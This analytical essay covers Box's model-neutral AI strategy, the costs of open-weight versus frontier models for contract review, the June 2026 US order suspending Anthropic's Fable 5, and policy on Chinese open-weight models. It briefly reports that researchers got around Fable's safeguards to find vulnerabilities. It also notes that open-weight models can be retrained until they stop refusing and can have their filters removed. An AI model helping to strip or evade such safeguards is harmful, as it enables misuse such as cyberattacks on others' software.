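In its August results statement, quoted in OpenCapital's *BOX Q2 2027 earnings* (2026), Box called itself "the model-neutral platform of choice". Box sells this neutrality, which also helps Levie answer investors who fear that AI agents will replace business software. He told Wheatley that Box was "much more of a platform" and didn't face the same problems as traditional software companies. If one developer's models became much better than the rest and it also offered good document storage, customers would have less reason to pay Box to connect them to several developers' models.

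Box gains from price competition as well. Levie told investors that Box's margins can rise when model developers cut their prices, so Box must pay for at least some of the model use in its own products. SaaStr, a publication about the software business, says that Box doesn't pay for the computing that models use, because Box charges for access to the documents they read. That can be true when customers bring their own agents.

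Levie may still be right about the model race and about prices. But he would have recommended neutrality either way, so his advice alone is weak evidence that a particular company needs it. He also has little reason to dwell on customers' remaining dependence on Box. A customer that reaches every model through Box can drop Anthropic or OpenAI fairly easily, but leaving Box would mean moving its files, permissions and automated workflows.

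## Open-weight models: cost, security and government restrictions

Open-weight models now create much of the price competition that Box hopes to benefit from. In posts on X in June and July 2026, Levie argued that companies will use both open-weight models and frontier models, the most capable ones available, and spend more on each. He was reacting partly to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

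### Dividing the work

In his July post, quoted in Webull's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Says Enterprise AI Will Combine Frontier and Lower-Cost*, Levie described using frontier models for new kinds of work and for planning complex workflows. Once a task becomes predictable, a company can move it to a cheaper open or closed model, or to one trained for that task. He warned against moving it too early, "as you don't know what you're optimizing for".

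Suppose a company starts by using a frontier model to find out when its supplier contracts renew. Staff check the answers and find that some contracts renew automatically unless the company gives 90 days' notice, and that later amendments change the dates in others, so they rewrite the instructions to cover both cases. After a few months they have several hundred checked answers, which the company needs in order to tell whether a cheaper model is good enough. If the cheaper model gets nearly all of them right, the company can switch to it.

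Levie thinks this process has no natural end. Frontier models keep opening up new uses while older uses move to cheaper models, so he expects spending on both kinds of model to rise "for years to come" (Miami Herald, *Box CEO says frontier and specialized AI models will keep growing*).

Spending data fit this so far. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI. In July, 6.1% of the customers that paid for AI paid for platforms that give access to open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found that this growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

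Levie's distinction between new and settled work may be less reliable. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, further trained Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Harvey says the resulting model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, which by Levie's account should go to frontier models. But this is Harvey's own result, and Harvey knows the field well, so the case also fits Levie's advice to specialise only after learning what the work requires. In a more typical case, Thomson Reuters moved document-review tasks from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

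### What reading 10,000 contracts costs

Take 10,000 contracts of 20,000 tokens each, with a 500-token answer for each one. The model reads 200 million tokens and writes 5 million. GLM-5.2 costs $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, so the job costs

200 × $1.40 + 5 × $4.40 = $302.

LLM Stats lists those prices for Z.ai and two other hosts, and Cloudflare charges the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 and $40 for the company's current frontier model, at which the same job would cost $1,800. Two newer Z.ai models can do the job for less than GLM-5.2. Doubleword, a hosting company, sells GLM 5.3 at half price for jobs that can wait up to 24 hours. Nolan reported the price of the other model, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

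| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | 10,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,800 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $302 |
| GLM 5.3, 24-hour batch | $0.70 | $2.20 | $151 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.50 | $32.50 |

Fable is one of the more expensive models, and Anthropic itself recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday office work. Bills also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers, because developers usually charge for reasoning as output. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per contract, GLM-5.2 would cost $390 and Fable $2,600.

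GLM-5.2 saves $1,498 in the basic example, or about 15 cents a contract. If each error costs $50 of a lawyer's time to fix, the saving is gone once GLM-5.2 makes about 30 more errors than Fable, which is 0.3% of the contracts. If a missed notice date commits the company to another year of a $5,000 service, a single extra error would cost more than the job saves. Running the job every day would multiply both the savings and the errors, so the acceptable error rate would stay the same.

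Testing is easier to justify when a job is repeated. A company that spends $10,000 checking and adjusting the cheaper model recovers the money on the seventh run, but would never recover it on a one-time job. It could also run everything through GLM-5.2 and send the hardest tenth to Fable, for about $482 in total. That works only if the company can tell which contracts are hard, and a cheap model can give wrong answers with high confidence.

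### The June order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

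Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government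 also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Levie posted his response on 14 June, while both models were still off. He argued that withdrawals like this push countries toward open-weight models, and that governments should therefore regulate applications more than models.

The first half of his argument is plausible. A foreign bank that had started using Fable lost access on a Friday evening without notice, and nobody can switch off a model the bank has already downloaded. But there is little sign that the order itself changed what countries or companies chose. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* attributes the growth of open models mainly to price and the freedom to customise them. The bank could also have protected itself by using several closed models, as Box's customers can.

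Levie's preference for regulating applications suits some risks better than others. A government can set rules for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, whichever model the bank picks, and then inspect the bank. The June order concerned people using a model to find flaws in other people's software. An attacker who does that on his own machines has no product or customers for a regulator to inspect. Hacking is already illegal, but the authorities usually catch attackers only after the damage is done. Levie's wording allows some regulation of models, and rules on applications would apply to companies like Box, so he wasn't simply asking for lighter treatment. Anthropic objected to the order too, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

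Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, replied to Levie that nobody has a clear financial reason to train the largest open models. Whoever trains one pays the whole cost, and other companies can then sell access to it.

Some companies have a reason to release open models. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run them, and Webull reported that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on such models over five years. Moonshot is trying to get American cloud companies to pay it up to 30% of what they earn from hosting Kimi K3, according to Nolan. But DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million in the first seven months of 2026. Mollick's point looks partly right, because the supply of open models depends on companies that profit from something else and on investors willing to bear losses.

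The supply of open-weight models depends heavily on China. The AI platform Hugging Face found that a Chinese laboratory had produced the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026. If countries turn to open weights as Levie expects, many will depend on Chinese companies for new models, though they can keep using the ones they already have.

### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

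Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and performed nearly as well as American frontier models. The company published the model's weights on 27 July. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that it was the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

By then US officials were already discussing restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubted that K3 could have been built on Fable 5's answers, because Fable had been public for such a short time.

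On 24 July, Box and 24 other organisations published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Levie did not sign in his own name, as the list contains only organisations. The signatories recommended keeping frontier models for frontier problems and using efficient, specialised ones everywhere else, which is close to what Levie had written earlier that month. Google and OpenAI joined within days. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August.

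Anthropic did not sign. In a statement published by the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted instead to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

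Masnick replied that these measures would remove much of what makes open models good. The first two would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though Amodei gives national security as his reason. Other companies' positions also fit their interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money can help predict its view of open weights. Box would also benefit from cheap open models.

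### Where US policy stands

The US government has not banned businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June the Trump administration held off putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on a trade blacklist, although an interagency panel had approved the move. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no general commercial ban in October.

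Instead, the government has targeted the computing power that Chinese developers use. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Anthropic had added defences against distillation the month before. Policy has moved closer to Amodei's first two measures than to a ban.

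Two proposals in Congress matter more to companies like Box. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using restricted Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models made by listed Chinese developers, including Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from those, which could include Harvey's and Thomson Reuters'. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

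### What Box offers

Levie told investors in August that Box was "quite excited" about some upcoming open-weight models and expected to add them in the second half, according to Constellation Research. In November, Box announced that it was adding one, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Box taps Nvidia's AI models to build a rich context layer* that Levie suggested using the model for jobs such as searching loan applications and finding precedents in contracts.

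Open models are still a small part of what Box offers. On 16 November, its core language models included Nemotron, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3.1. All three are in the cheapest tier, and only Nemotron works with the Box Agent. Mistral Small was still in preview, which means Box had not fully tested its performance at scale. Nemotron, which can't read images, is therefore the only real option for a customer who wants to follow Levie's advice and move a multi-step task to an open model inside Box.

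Box didn't offer any models from Chinese developers, including the GLM models that Levie had discussed, and it doesn't explain why in the catalogue. Levie's criteria for data retention and hosting wouldn't necessarily rule them out, because an American cloud company can run a Chinese open-weight model without sending anything to China. Box's promise to use "trusted vendors" might rule them out, but government sales seem the most likely reason. Under the bills in Congress, a Chinese model inside Box could endanger contracts with customers such as the US Air Force.

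Box also chooses which customer-enabled models to offer, and its catalogue doesn't describe a way to add a customer's own model. A company that wants to use GLM or a model it trained itself can run it in an outside agent and connect that agent to Box, but it would then have to host the model or find someone else to host it.

### Keeping data in, and losing control of the model

A company can best address worries about training and data retention by running an open-weight model on its own machines, because no model provider receives its prompts. Using the model through someone else's service doesn't give the same protection. The $302 price is for a hosted model, so the contracts would be with Z.ai or another host. Judging by the names in Box's catalogue, its three open models run on IBM's and Microsoft's clouds, so text from customers' files goes there too. Self-hosting can be expensive. At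 one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to hold its weights, far more than one chip has, so most small firms would need a smaller model.

The developer isn't involved after a company downloads the model, which protects the company's data but also creates the safety problem. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could turn the model off, add a filter and turn it back on. Moonshot can't do that to copies of K3 on other people's machines. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Separate filters don't help much, because the person running the model can leave them out. The developer also has no record of repeated attempts to misuse the model.

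Export controls can't undo this either. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chip controls are an attempt at this, since they apply before a model exists.

Levie does not appear to have answered this problem himself, but the letter that Box signed does address it. Its signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, and that more people can examine an open model for faults.

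That argument is reasonable for software, where defenders can often quickly fix flaws they find, but much weaker for biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants models tested before release to determine which are too dangerous to publish, and says the testing would have to be global and include China.

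A law firm that uses Kimi K3 to read contracts barely adds to these dangers, because attackers can already download the same weights. But the firm takes on work that a provider would otherwise do, such as securing the servers and watching for misuse by its own staff.
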